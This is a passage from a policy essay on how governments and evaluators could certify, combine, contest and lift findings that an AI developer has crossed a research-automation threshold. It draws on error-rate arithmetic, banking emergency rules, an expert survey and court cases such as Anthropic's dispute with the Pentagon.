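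The incentive would be reversed for a provisional finding about research automation, because the developer would want to be free of it and the certifier would be under pressure to let it lapse. A fixed date for the final decision would help, as long as the certifier also said in advance what would happen if the evidence were still unclear. The date should depend on how quickly new evidence arrives. A month is enough to test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, but in the example it adds only one more score. After six months there would be scores for eleven models, enough for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real doubling.

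### The uses of a late finding

A recession ends, but a faster pace of research may continue, so a late finding can still bring in safeguards for the next models. It can't protect anyone from the models the company built and used in the meantime.

Late findings also let people hold companies to account. METR's November review came too late to affect how Anthropic handled its July models, but it gave readers reason to re-examine the company's August statement. A developer that expects someone to check its denials a year later has more reason to word them carefully.

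Dates set afterwards are also the only way to learn which early signals to trust. Sahm could set her threshold at a half-point rise in unemployment because the committee had already dated earlier recessions, so she could see what unemployment did at the start of each one. A certifier with a few dated accelerations could do the same with staff surveys, computing records and test scores. So far there are only one or two, and they have different causes, since Epoch AI links the 2024 speed-up to reasoning models.

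Dating a crossing afterwards requires records from before it. Anthropic plans to keep comprehensive logs of critical AI development once it has met its threshold. The months before the crossing, which a later investigator would most want to examine, may therefore be the worst documented.

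## Should one body decide, or several?

Developers, government institutes, independent evaluators and elected officials would all make mistakes as certifiers, but for different reasons. A developer may lean towards the finding that suits it, and an evaluator may never see the decisive records. A second body could catch some of these mistakes but would add some of its own. The rule for combining the two bodies' findings determines whether missed crossings or false alarms become more common.

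### Five ways to combine findings

A sole certifier decides alone, even if it has to take advice first, as the WHO's Director-General did on mpox. Under a two-key rule, two bodies must both find that the threshold has been crossed before the determination takes effect. Under an any-party rule, a finding by either one is enough. Three bodies can decide by majority. A developer's own finding can also stand unless an outside body rejects it.

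Suppose each body misses 30 per cent of true crossings and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of cases without a crossing. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so an error by one body doesn't make an error by another more likely.

- Under an any-party rule with two bodies, a crossing goes unnoticed only if both miss it, which happens in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent of cases. But both must avoid a false alarm, which they manage in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of cases, so false alarms rise to 19 per cent.
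- Under a two-key rule, both must notice the crossing. They do so in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent of cases, so they miss 51 per cent. False alarms fall to 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent.
- With a majority of three, at least two bodies must make the same mistake. They miss about 22 per cent of crossings and raise false alarms in about 3 per cent of other cases.

Suppose the developer's finding stands by default, and the outside body corrects half of the developer's wrong findings and overturns 5 per cent of the correct ones. The miss rate is then 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 19 per cent, and the false alarm rate is about 10 per cent.

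The last column of the table assumes that one review in ten concerns a company that really has crossed its threshold.

| Design | Missed crossings | False alarms | Share of declarations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole certifier | 30% | 10% | 44% |
| Any-party rule, two bodies | 9% | 19% | 35% |
| Two-key rule | 51% | 1% | 84% |
| Majority of three | 22% | 3% | 76% |
| Developer's finding, unless rejected | 19% | 10% | 49% |

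Requiring two of three bodies to agree produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than relying on a sole certifier, but it takes three competent bodies, and few organisations can do this work. With only two bodies, reducing misses increases false alarms. If any one body could declare the threshold crossed, nearly two-thirds of declarations would be wrong, which could lead people to ignore them.

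The figures also hold only if every body reports what it believes. A developer that expects to lose a great deal from a crossing may never admit to one. Under a two-key rule, its silence would block every determination. Under an any-party rule it does less harm, because the outside body can still act alone and misses only its usual 30 per cent of crossings. With a majority of three, both of the other bodies have to agree, so they miss 51 per cent.

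### Two keys to continue, one to stop

The strictness of a rule that requires several approvals depends on what the bodies are approving. When Anthropic's policy requires the two executives who normally decide, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust all to approve a risk report, any one of the four can stop the company.

The same reversal applies to certifiers. If two bodies must agree that a company *has* crossed the threshold before it faces new duties, they will miss 51 per cent of crossings. If they must agree that it has *not* crossed before it can continue as usual, they will miss only 9 per cent, but the false alarm rate will be 19 per cent. Legislators who ask for two independent sign-offs therefore have to decide which finding needs them.

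Anthropic's policy also has a rule that any one of several parties can trigger. A public risk report counts as "significantly redacted" if the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust judges that it is. But that judgement makes an outside review compulsory only once Anthropic has found that a threshold has been crossed, so the rule doesn't help if the company misses a crossing.

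### Bodies that share the developer's data

The arithmetic above assumes that certifiers are independent, but certifiers of research automation would have little independence. If two bodies work from the same developer's records and those records are misleading, both will probably be wrong.

Suppose each body still misses 30 per cent of crossings, but in 20 per cent of crossings the developer's data hide the change from everyone. Each body then misses an eighth of the other crossings through its own errors. If those errors are independent, an any-party rule with two bodies misses 0.2 + 0.8 × (1/8)², or 21 per cent, of crossings, instead of the 9 per cent it would miss if all misses were independent. Ten bodies would still miss 20 per cent.

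A two-key rule gives less protection against false alarms when the bodies use the same data. If the data would mislead all of them in 5 per cent of the cases where the threshold has not been crossed, the rule's false alarm rate rises from 1 per cent to about 5 per cent.

Anthropic and METR both put the acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark scores at about 1.9, but METR took the scores from Anthropic, so the two estimates are not fully independent. If the company's older scores were too low, which METR thought possible, both estimates are too high. METR used its own methods and interpreted the evidence itself, so it could more easily catch a mistake in Anthropic's reasoning than one in Anthropic's data.

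Evaluators with different data can reach different answers. IFP reports that Anthropic's benchmarking suggested a new, faster trend beginning with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. One possible reason is that outsiders can score only released models, so they can miss a speed-up.

A more independent body can therefore know less, but may still be worth adding. Suppose one body misses 30 per cent of crossings, and a second, which never sees the developer's records, misses half but makes its mistakes independently. Under an any-party rule, the two together miss 15 per cent. If the second body were instead well informed but relied on the same data as the first, they would miss 21 per cent. The less informed body could use cloud providers' records, whistleblowers' reports or its own tests of released models.

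### Matching the rule to the response

An any-party rule suits a mildly disruptive response, such as an inspection, and a two-key rule suits a highly disruptive one, such as a halt to training. The following example again assumes independent errors, with ten of 100 reviews concerning a true crossing. A needless inspection counts as a loss of 1 unit, and failing to inspect after a crossing counts as a loss of 30. A halt would prevent more harm than an inspection, so failing to order one after a crossing counts as a loss of 100, but a needless halt counts as a loss of 300.

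| Design | Total cost if a finding triggers an inspection | Total cost if a finding triggers a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Sole certifier | 99 | 3,000 |
| Any-party rule, two bodies | 44 | 5,220 |
| Two-key rule | 154 | 780 |
| Majority of three | 67 | 972 |

The best rule for a halt depends on how much harm each mistake does, and the harm values used here are invented. With these error rates, a two-key rule beats a majority of three only if a needless halt does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a missed crossing. The majority rule is better if the two mistakes are equally harmful, and an any-party rule is better, even for a halt, if a missed crossing is much worse.

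A law could also use both rules in sequence. Either body could order an inspection, but both would have to agree before a halt. If the better evidence from the inspection cut each body's misses from 30 to 10 per cent, the combined procedure would miss 1 − (0.91 × 0.81), or 26 per cent, of the crossings that called for a halt, about half as many as a two-key rule alone. The EU's AI Act has a similar structure, since its scientific panel can raise a qualified alert but only the Commission can act against a model.

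### Three keys for a failing bank

American banking law already has a rule of this kind. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures bank deposits up to $250,000 and takes over banks that fail. It must normally use the cheapest way to do so, and it can't protect larger deposits if that would add to its insurance fund's losses. Congress imposed these restrictions in 1991, after regulators in the 1980s had kept troubled banks open, which often increased the losses.

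The law allows an exception when the cheapest method would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the board of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, must recommend it. The Treasury Secretary then decides after consulting the president. All three must agree because a wrong decision could cost billions.

The test came in March 2023, when California's regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday the 10th and New York's closed Signature Bank two days later. According to GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, both boards voted unanimously, and the Secretary invoked the exception for both banks that Sunday. The process took about two days.

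A rule that requires approval from several bodies can therefore work quickly, but the banking agencies already had most of the information they needed. Bank supervisors can demand records by law, and that weekend they collected current figures on withdrawals. METR needed eleven weeks at Anthropic and had to start by gathering data. Certifiers of research automation could match the banking agencies' speed only if they had access before the question arose.

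The three decisions were not very independent. Tetrick (2023) told the FDIC's board in *Systemic Risk Exception Recommendation* that the Federal Reserve and the Treasury Secretary already expected to agree. Before the board met, FDIC lawyers had shared the supporting documents with Treasury staff and revised them where appropriate. One of the board's five members is always the Comptroller of the Currency, who heads a bureau of the Treasury. The Treasury consulted investors and checked public filings itself, but it learned from the other agencies that depositors were pulling their money out of more banks.

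Coordinating made sense with only a weekend to act, but it made the three votes weaker evidence than three separate judgements would have been. Nobody knows whether the decision was a false alarm. GAO found that withdrawals slowed the following week and thought the rescue had probably helped, but couldn't tell what would have happened without it. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) warns that officials with broad powers may have "itchy trigger fingers", and suggests that other banks might have coped without help. The FDIC expects the rescue to cost $16.7 billion, which it is recovering from 110 banks.

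Requiring several bodies to agree also did little to stop officials from stretching the exception. The Congressional Research Service counts five uses in 2008 and 2009, none of them for a bank that the FDIC had taken over. Two were for programmes that were also open to healthy banks. In 2010 Congress limited the exception to banks that the FDIC had taken over. When every body wants to act, only a tight definition restrains them, and "dramatic acceleration" leaves much more room for judgement than "the FDIC has taken over this bank".

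In two of those five cases, the government announced its plan even though the Treasury never made the formal finding. A declaration of a research crossing could likewise become public without the approval of both keyholders. If one keyholder's recommendation leaked, investors and rival developers would react before the other had decided.

The FDIC staff also proposed separating the finding from the decisions that followed it. Under their draft resolution, the board would have to vote again, by a two-thirds majority, before selling any of the banks, and every member would see all the bids. Certifiers could likewise agree that a company had crossed its threshold, then vote separately on each costly measure.

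### What experts said in 2024

Experts tend to favour shared decisions about thresholds. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) covers 166 of the 379 experts invited in autumn 2024 by researchers at the University of Oxford, GovAI and the OECD. The experts rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Mean rating |
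|---|---|
| **Who should set thresholds** | |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| **Who should verify whether a system exceeds them** | |
| Accredited third parties | 1.28 |
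| State bodies | 0.89 |
| AI companies | 0.79 |

The experts strongly opposed letting companies write thresholds alone, but were fairly comfortable with companies checking whether they had crossed them. These views may be consistent if outsiders check too, and the statement with the most support in the survey was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). The experts rated each kind of verifier separately, giving third parties a high score and companies a lower one, so the ratings don't show whether they think both should have to agree.

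Private-sector respondents were much less supportive than the others of telling an independent public body when a system exceeded a capability threshold (0.5 against 1.33). An outside body can't help certify that a threshold has been crossed if nobody tells it that this may have happened.

The survey results are a dated guide to research automation. The survey covered thresholds of all kinds, and about 70 per cent of those invited belonged to the OECD's own network of AI experts. Schuett and colleagues also say the questions may have implied that thresholds were desirable.

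### Deadlock and buck-passing

Two bodies with the error rates in the example would disagree in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42 per cent of cases where the threshold had been crossed, and in 18 per cent of cases where it had not. Under a two-key rule, every such disagreement leaves the default in place, which usually means that nothing happens. A body that opposes a declaration can therefore block it by delaying its answer.

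A third body could break ties. This would give the same result as a majority vote of three, but the third body would have to review a case only when the other two disagreed. If one review in ten concerned a true crossing, the third body would be needed in about one review in five. Few people can do this work, so this would save a lot of their time. Another remedy is a deadline, after which a measure that imposes little burden, such as an inspection, takes effect even if the bodies still disagree.

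A body that knows another will also check has less reason to check carefully. This buck-passing is hard to notice because it need not cause any disagreement. Under an any-party rule, either of two bodies can certify a crossing. If each becomes less careful and misses 55 per cent of crossings instead of 30, together they miss 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30 per cent, the same as one careful body. Under a two-key rule, both must sign, and each may sign too readily because it trusts the other to object. If each one's false alarm rate rises from 10 to 32 per cent, their combined rate is about 10 per cent, which is no better than one careful body.

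Each body could write down its finding and reasons before seeing the other's, then publish them. That would make a careless opinion easier to trace, though two bodies relying on the same misleading data could still reach the same wrong answer.

Some bodies may avoid ruling on whether a threshold has been crossed. METR could call a July crossing plausible without deciding whether it had happened, because the official determination belonged to Anthropic. American law addresses this problem for financial companies whose failure threatens the whole system. Under the U.S. Code's *Systemic risk determination*, when the Treasury Secretary asks, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve must consider whether to recommend a government takeover, though the Secretary can't dictate their answer. A legislature could likewise require certifiers to consider whether a threshold has been crossed whenever an evaluator,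 a developer or a set number of a developer's employees asked for a finding.

### Lifting a declaration

A rule for declaring a crossing needs a matching rule for withdrawing the declaration. The table shows how likely the declaration is to survive if both bodies review it every three months, with the same error rates as before.

| Who can lift it | True crossing, after one review | True crossing, after four reviews | False alarm, after one review | False alarm, after two reviews |
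|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either body alone | 49% | 6% | 1% | Almost 0% |
| Only both together | 91% | 69% | 19% | 4% |

If either body alone can lift a declaration, a correct one will probably be removed within six months. Requiring both to agree keeps most correct declarations in place for a year and still removes 96 per cent of false alarms within two reviews. If a measure is not very burdensome, it therefore makes sense to let either body impose it and to require both to remove it. These figures overstate how well both rules work because they treat each review as independent, when a body that has misread the data once will often misread them again.

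An expiry date can change this balance without anyone noticing. If a halt ends after six months unless both bodies renew it, either can end it by doing nothing. Expiry dates suit measures that are meant to be temporary. The FDIC's October 2008 guarantee on new bank debt covered only debt issued over the next year, so nobody had to prove that the crisis was over. Officials could use a short, renewable halt in the same way, but they should expect the company to lobby whichever body seems less committed to the halt.

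The test for lifting a declaration should also differ from the test for making one. With a single threshold of 2, an estimate that hovers around 2 would cross the line repeatedly as new models were scored. A certifier could declare a crossing at a factor of 2 and lift it only after the factor had stayed below, say, 1.5 for several models. It would still have to allow for the effect of its own declaration, because if a company limits its research in response, the pace will fall, and lifting the limits for that reason would let it rise again.

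For a costly measure, it is better to ask whether the company's safeguards have caught up. Schuett and colleagues found support (0.83) for pausing development when a system exceeds a capability threshold and the company lacks adequate safeguards, until the system no longer exceeds the threshold. They defined these thresholds by a model's abilities and safeguards together, so a company could end the pause by improving its safeguards. Support was stronger (1.27) for a pause after a system crosses a "red line", which they defined by abilities alone. Better safeguards would therefore not end that pause, and the company might have to retrain or abandon the model.

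Anthropic's November determination rests on an expected doubling. There is no obvious test for when to withdraw it, and the company's policy has no procedure for reversing it. A slow year might mean the expectation was wrong, or only that the doubling was late. A certifier that declares a crossing based on a forecast should therefore say in advance whether the declaration lapses if the forecast fails.

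## What happens when a determination is contested?

Someone will dispute almost any determination about research automation, because the evidence is ambiguous and a lot of money depends on the outcome. A developer may call an agency's finding a false alarm, while an evaluator, an employee or a rival may think a developer has missed a crossing. Courts hear only some of these disputes.

### Disputes that never reach a court

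Developers now certify for themselves whether they have crossed a threshold, and their policies give outsiders no right of appeal. An evaluator can publish its disagreement, as METR did over Anthropic's August report, but the developer doesn't have to answer. Anthropic's employees can anonymously report a breach of its policy, but an honest misjudgement of the acceleration factor isn't a breach. A rival can complain to California's attorney general that a company has made false safety statements. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, so the rival can't seek them itself if the office ignores its complaint.

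Shareholders have slightly more power. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Under Delaware law, shareholders who own 2 per cent of a listed company, or $2 million worth of shares if that is less, can sue directors who fail to do so. They would probably lose a case about a close technical judgement, because the law protects directors whose decision was informed, disinterested and within the bounds of ordinary good sense.

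Accounting has a rule for such disagreements that AI evaluation lacks. An American public company that changes its auditor must report the change within four business days and describe any important disagreement with the auditor over the previous two years. The old auditor then writes a letter stating whether it agrees with that description. Under the same rule, an AI developer that shut out a critical evaluator would have to publish the criticism.

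### Suing a government agency

No American agency has the power to certify that a developer has crossed a research automation threshold. If Congress gave an agency that power, a developer that disputed its finding would probably sue under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The act covers only "final" actions, meaning that the agency has finished deciding and that legal consequences follow. In *FTC v. Standard Oil of California* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled that a company could not sue merely because an agency had opened a case against it. A certifier could therefore start an inquiry without first defending it in court, although the developer could resist orders to hand over particular records.

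A developer facing a false alarm can usually get into court within days, but people who think the agency has missed a crossing would have a much weaker case. Under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), courts generally won't review an agency's choice not to enforce a law, though they can sometimes make an agency answer a formal request. In 1999 campaigners asked the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. The agency refused, and in 2007 the Supreme Court told it to justify its refusal under the law. In December 2009, ten years after the request, the agency formally found that the gases endangered the public.

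How a developer can challenge a finding also depends on who signs it. The Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act. If the president declared a crossing on the advice of the Super Intelligence Force, a developer would have to argue that the declaration violated the Constitution or another law, or sue the agencies that carried it out.

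### What the judges check

Under the 1946 act, a court sets aside a finding that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The agency must have considered the relevant evidence and explained how that evidence led to its conclusion. Judges look only at the reasons the agency gave when it acted, so its lawyers can't supply new ones later.

Courts are most reluctant to second-guess an agency's scientific predictions. In *Baltimore Gas* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule that told licensing boards to assume that permanently buried nuclear waste would release no radiation. The Court ruled this way because the Commission had acknowledged the uncertainty and weighed it. An agency that estimated a developer's acceleration factor at 2.1, and explained why it preferred that figure to 1.4, could expect similar deference.

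Courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but in *Loper Bright* (2024) the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. If Congress copied Anthropic's definition, which leaves unclear whether AI must supply the whole doubling or only a substantial part, a judge would now settle that question. Congress could avoid this by expressly giving the agency the power to define the threshold. Judges would then ask only whether the agency had stayed within that power and acted reasonably.

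*MetLife v. FSOC* (2016) shows the limits of deference to predictions. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of American financial regulators, found in December 2014 that distress at the insurer MetLife could threaten the whole economy. The finding would have put the company under Federal Reserve supervision. A federal judge cancelled it for three reasons:

- The council's own guidance said it would consider how likely a company was to get into trouble, but it simply assumed that MetLife would.
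- It did not estimate the losses that MetLife's failure would cause other firms.
- It refused to consider what the finding would cost MetLife.

The government dropped its appeal in 2018. A certifier of research automation could easily make the same mistakes. If it said it would measure each developer against that developer's own past trend and then used an index of all developers, it would have to explain the change. It would also need a reasoned forecast to support a finding that a company "expects" a doubling.

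Courts can block a finding that rests on thin evidence, even when the agency invokes national security. In January 2021 the Pentagon listed the phone maker Xiaomi as a "Communist Chinese military company", which would have forced American investors to sell their shares. The Pentagon relied mainly on Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and on a state award to its founder. The judge noted that both technologies were becoming standard in consumer electronics and that hundreds of entrepreneurs had won the award, including the head of an infant-formula company. He blocked the listing in March, and the Pentagon dropped it in May. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes a similar ruling from August 2026, in which a judge blocked the listing of the drug-services company WuXi AppTec because all three of the Pentagon's reasons were factually deficient.

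A developer that successfully challenges a determination in court usually gets a new decision from the agency, not a ruling that it never crossed the threshold. The agency can gather more evidence, write better reasons and reach the same finding.

### The right to see the evidence and reply

Companies can also win because the agency did not give them a fair chance to respond. In 2012 Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, bought four wind-farm projects near a Navy training area in Oregon. President Obama ordered it to sell them on the advice of CFIUS, the committee that screens foreign investment. The law barred courts from reviewing the president's decision. But in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court ruled that judges could still review how he had reached it, and that the Constitution entitled Ralls to see the unclassified evidence and reply before the decision.

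In August 2026, the same court applied this rule to Hesai, which makes sensors for cars. The Pentagon had put Hesai on its current list of Chinese military companies without first showing it the evidence (Judge Garcia, *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, 2026). Defence officials argued that advance notice would let companies hide their ties to foreign governments. The judges wanted a specific reason to fear this from Hesai, which already knew that the Pentagon was watching it.

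The drone maker DJI had lost on this point in its own challenge four days earlier. The court rejected three of its four arguments, including the one about fair process, as McNabb (2026) reported in *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation*. A damaged reputation alone doesn't create a right to a hearing, so DJI and Hesai each had to show some further loss. DJI claimed only that the listing broadly shut it out of its trade, but Hesai showed that it had lost the right to be considered for certain government contracts.

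A purely informative declaration about research automation could hurt a developer without giving it a right to reply. If the declaration triggered legal restrictions, the developer would have a much stronger claim to see the evidence before it was issued.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The closest existing parallel is a dispute about how the military may use AI. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to replace those restrictions with "all lawful uses". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. Anthropic is the only American company to have received this label, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department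 of War*.

| | Federal trial court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Pause during the case | Granted on 26 March | Refused on 8 April, with a fast schedule instead |
| Did Anthropic fit the legal definition? | No | Yes, because the law requires no bad motive |
| Lack of advance notice | Breached the right to fair process | Harmless, because Anthropic was able to reply later |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against criticism | The Pentagon acted over a contract term |
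| Outcome | Designation set aside on 27 August | Designation upheld on 25 September, by two votes to one |

The Californian judge, Rita Lin, found the evidence very thin. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo written after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. The memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during military operations. Anthropic showed that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government offered no contrary evidence. Lin thought advance notice would have cleared up this misunderstanding. Emil Michael, who wrote the memo, is now one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force.

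According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the D.C. Circuit's majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. Under the 2018 law at issue, a company can be a risk if it might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, whatever its intentions. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought "manipulate" implied deception and did not cover a company that openly enforces its terms. She feared that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. An official who could declare that a research automation threshold had been crossed would have similar leverage over developers.

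Each court first had to decide whether the designation before it should stay in force while the case went on. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit set out the usual test for a pause, which considers whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it will suffer harm that can't be repaired later, whether a pause would harm the other side, and what the public interest requires. The judges accepted that Anthropic could lose money it would never recover, but they refused a pause because they gave more weight to the military's control of its AI during a conflict than to the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". An agency that had ordered a halt to training could make a similar argument, though a halt would do the developer far more damage.

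The ruling on notice is in tension with *Hesai*, in which different judges of the same court had refused five weeks earlier to assume that a hearing would have changed nothing. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its evidence for the designation on 19 March, sixteen days after making it, and rejected the company's reply in June. The majority held that Anthropic could no longer show that the late notice had harmed it. It also accepted that urgency had justified hearing the company after the designation.

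A certifier of research automation would find urgency harder to prove, because if it needed eight months of test scores to detect a doubling, it could hardly claim that it had no time to give two weeks' notice.

Neither case is over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not ruled by mid-November. Morse expects it to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The government's appeal in the Californian case was also still open in October. For now one designation stands, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and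 bar contractors from using it on Pentagon work.

### Secret evidence in court

American judges have dealt with secret evidence most often in cases about terrorist designations. When the secretary of state designates a foreign terrorist organisation, the law lets the government show classified evidence to the judges alone. In *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), the D.C. Circuit ruled that the secretary can keep the classified evidence secret but must normally warn the group, disclose the unclassified evidence and accept a written reply before making the designation final.

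In 2010 the court found that the secretary had broken this rule by refusing to lift the designation of the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran without first letting the group see the unclassified material. The court sent the case back but left the designation in place. Two years later the secretary still hadn't decided, so the court set a four-month deadline, and the State Department removed the group from the list in September 2012. A contested finding can thus stay in force for years after the court faults it.

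Another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, held in *Al Haramain* (2012) that the Treasury should have considered giving the accused an unclassified summary of the secret evidence, or should have let a lawyer with a security clearance see it.

A developer contesting a research automation finding would start in a better position than these groups, because most of the evidence would come from its own records. But it might also need its rivals' scores, which it wouldn't have, since including other developers' models lowered METR's estimate for Anthropic. In patent and antitrust cases, judges often let only outside lawyers and experts see a competitor's secrets, and the same arrangement could work here. A foreign developer with no American business or property might have no constitutional right to see any of the evidence.

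### The European route

A developer can challenge a European Commission decision in the EU's General Court, normally within two months, and can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. For example, it could challenge a decision to put its model in the AI Act's systemic-risk category, but not the scientific panel's alert, which is only a preparatory step. From six months after such a decision, it can also ask the Commission to reassess the model. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and let the developer respond. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

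European judges also give officials room on complex technical questions, but they must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and complete, and whether it supports the conclusion. The Court of Justice held this in *Tetra Laval* (2005), when it upheld the cancellation of a forecast-based decision to block a merger. That would matter for any finding based on an expected doubling.

A lawsuit doesn't suspend the Commission's decision. A judge can suspend it if the case is plausible and the harm is urgent, but European judges rarely treat financial loss as irreparable unless it threatens the company's survival. The D.C. Circuit was more willing to treat Anthropic's financial loss as irreparable, but it still refused a pause.

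ByteDance, which owns TikTok, took this route after the Commission named it a "gatekeeper" in September 2023 under a law that presumes companies above certain sizes to be gatekeepers unless they show otherwise. ByteDance sued in November. In February 2024 a judge refused to suspend the decision, and in July the General Court ruled that the company's arguments were too weak to overcome the presumption. The case took eight months, which is quick for this kind of lawsuit. If developers were presumed to have crossed a threshold once their models saturated the agreed tests, similar lawsuits would probably follow.

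The EU's rules on secret evidence are fairly strict. In *Kadi* (2013), a case about a Saudi businessman on a sanctions list, the Court of Justice required the authorities to give him at least a summary of their reasons and to support at least one of those reasons with evidence. Since 2015 the General Court has had a procedure for considering security-sensitive material that the other side can't fully see.

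### Speed and fairness

| Finding | What the court did | Months from finding to ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi, military company | Blocked it during the case | 2 |
| Anthropic, supply-chain risk (D.C. Circuit) | Upheld it | 7 |
| MetLife, systemically important | Cancelled it | 15 |
| Ralls, forced sale | Ordered a fairer process | 22 |
| Hesai, second listing | Ordered a fairer process | 22 |

The fast-tracked Anthropic case took seven months, in which a developer moving at twice the normal pace would make fourteen months of progress. A finding that had no effect until the courts had finished would come too late to restrain the models that prompted it. But if a finding took effect immediately and was wrong, the developer could lose those fourteen months of progress to its rivals.

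Advance notice reduces mistakes but delays the response to real crossings. Suppose half of an agency's findings are right, the developer's reply would expose one in five of the false alarms, and each of those mistakes would otherwise restrict a company for seven months, until a court ruled. Notice then prevents an average of 0.5 × 0.2 × 7 = 0.7 months of wrongful restriction per finding. If the notice period is two weeks, it also delays the response to real crossings by an average of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 months per finding. Notice is therefore worthwhile unless a month's delay after a real crossing does more than 2.8 times as much harm as a month of wrongful restriction.

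If a court could rule within one month, the saving would fall to 0.1 months and notice would no longer be worthwhile when the harms are equal. Advance notice therefore matters less under a law that guarantees a very quick ruling than under one that leaves disputes to the ordinary courts. Under either law, the developer might use the warning to start its largest training run early. A temporary order against starting new large runs or deleting records would prevent this without deciding the dispute.

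### Four ways to handle an appeal

| Design | What happens during the dispute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate effect, quick review | The restrictions apply | Reviewers have little time to examine the evidence |
| Expert appeal board | Depends on the law | Few qualified people are free of conflicts |
| Automatic expiry | The restrictions apply until a fixed date | The agency can renew a flawed finding |
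| Duty to publish reasons | No effect on timing | Secrets may limit what the agency can explain |

American mine inspectors can immediately order everyone out of a dangerous area, and the order stays in force while the operator appeals to an independent commission. This works well when an inspector can see the danger and the mine can reopen within days. Financial law is even faster. If a failing financial company resists a government takeover, a judge has 24 hours to rule on the Treasury's request, and the takeover goes ahead if the judge misses the deadline. In 24 hours a judge could check that the right officials had signed a research automation finding, but not whether METR's eleven weeks of work supported it.

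An expert board with the power to decide afresh could recalculate an acceleration factor and replace the agency's answer, whereas courts ask whether the finding was reasonable. Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal mixes lawyers with economists, accountants and business people, usually in panels of three. A board for research automation would need people who had not worked on the original finding, and they may be hard to find because one nonprofit has done most of the relevant reviews. Statisticians and retired researchers could fill some of the seats.

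When a finding expires, the agency has to review it, but renewal can also make the finding harder to challenge. The law requires the Pentagon to republish its list of Chinese military companies every year until the end of 2030, according to Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (2026). While Hesai was suing over its first listing, the Pentagon withdrew that listing and immediately relisted the company, so Hesai had to amend its complaint. The Pentagon listed Hesai a third time in June 2026, before the appeals court had ruled on the second listing. The court still ruled, partly because the Pentagon might again fail to give notice. A law on research automation could keep renewals from disrupting a challenge by automatically applying the challenge to each new finding.

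The duty to publish reasons is the least burdensome of these rules. Since December 2024 the Pentagon has had to publish its justification for each company on the list. An agency with this duty has to write down its case before it acts, so the developer knows what to rebut. Judges hold an agency to the reasons it gave at the time, so officials also have reason to include their doubts, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did. If the reasons would reveal a developer's methods, the agency could give the full version to the developer and the court and publish a version that leaves the methods out.
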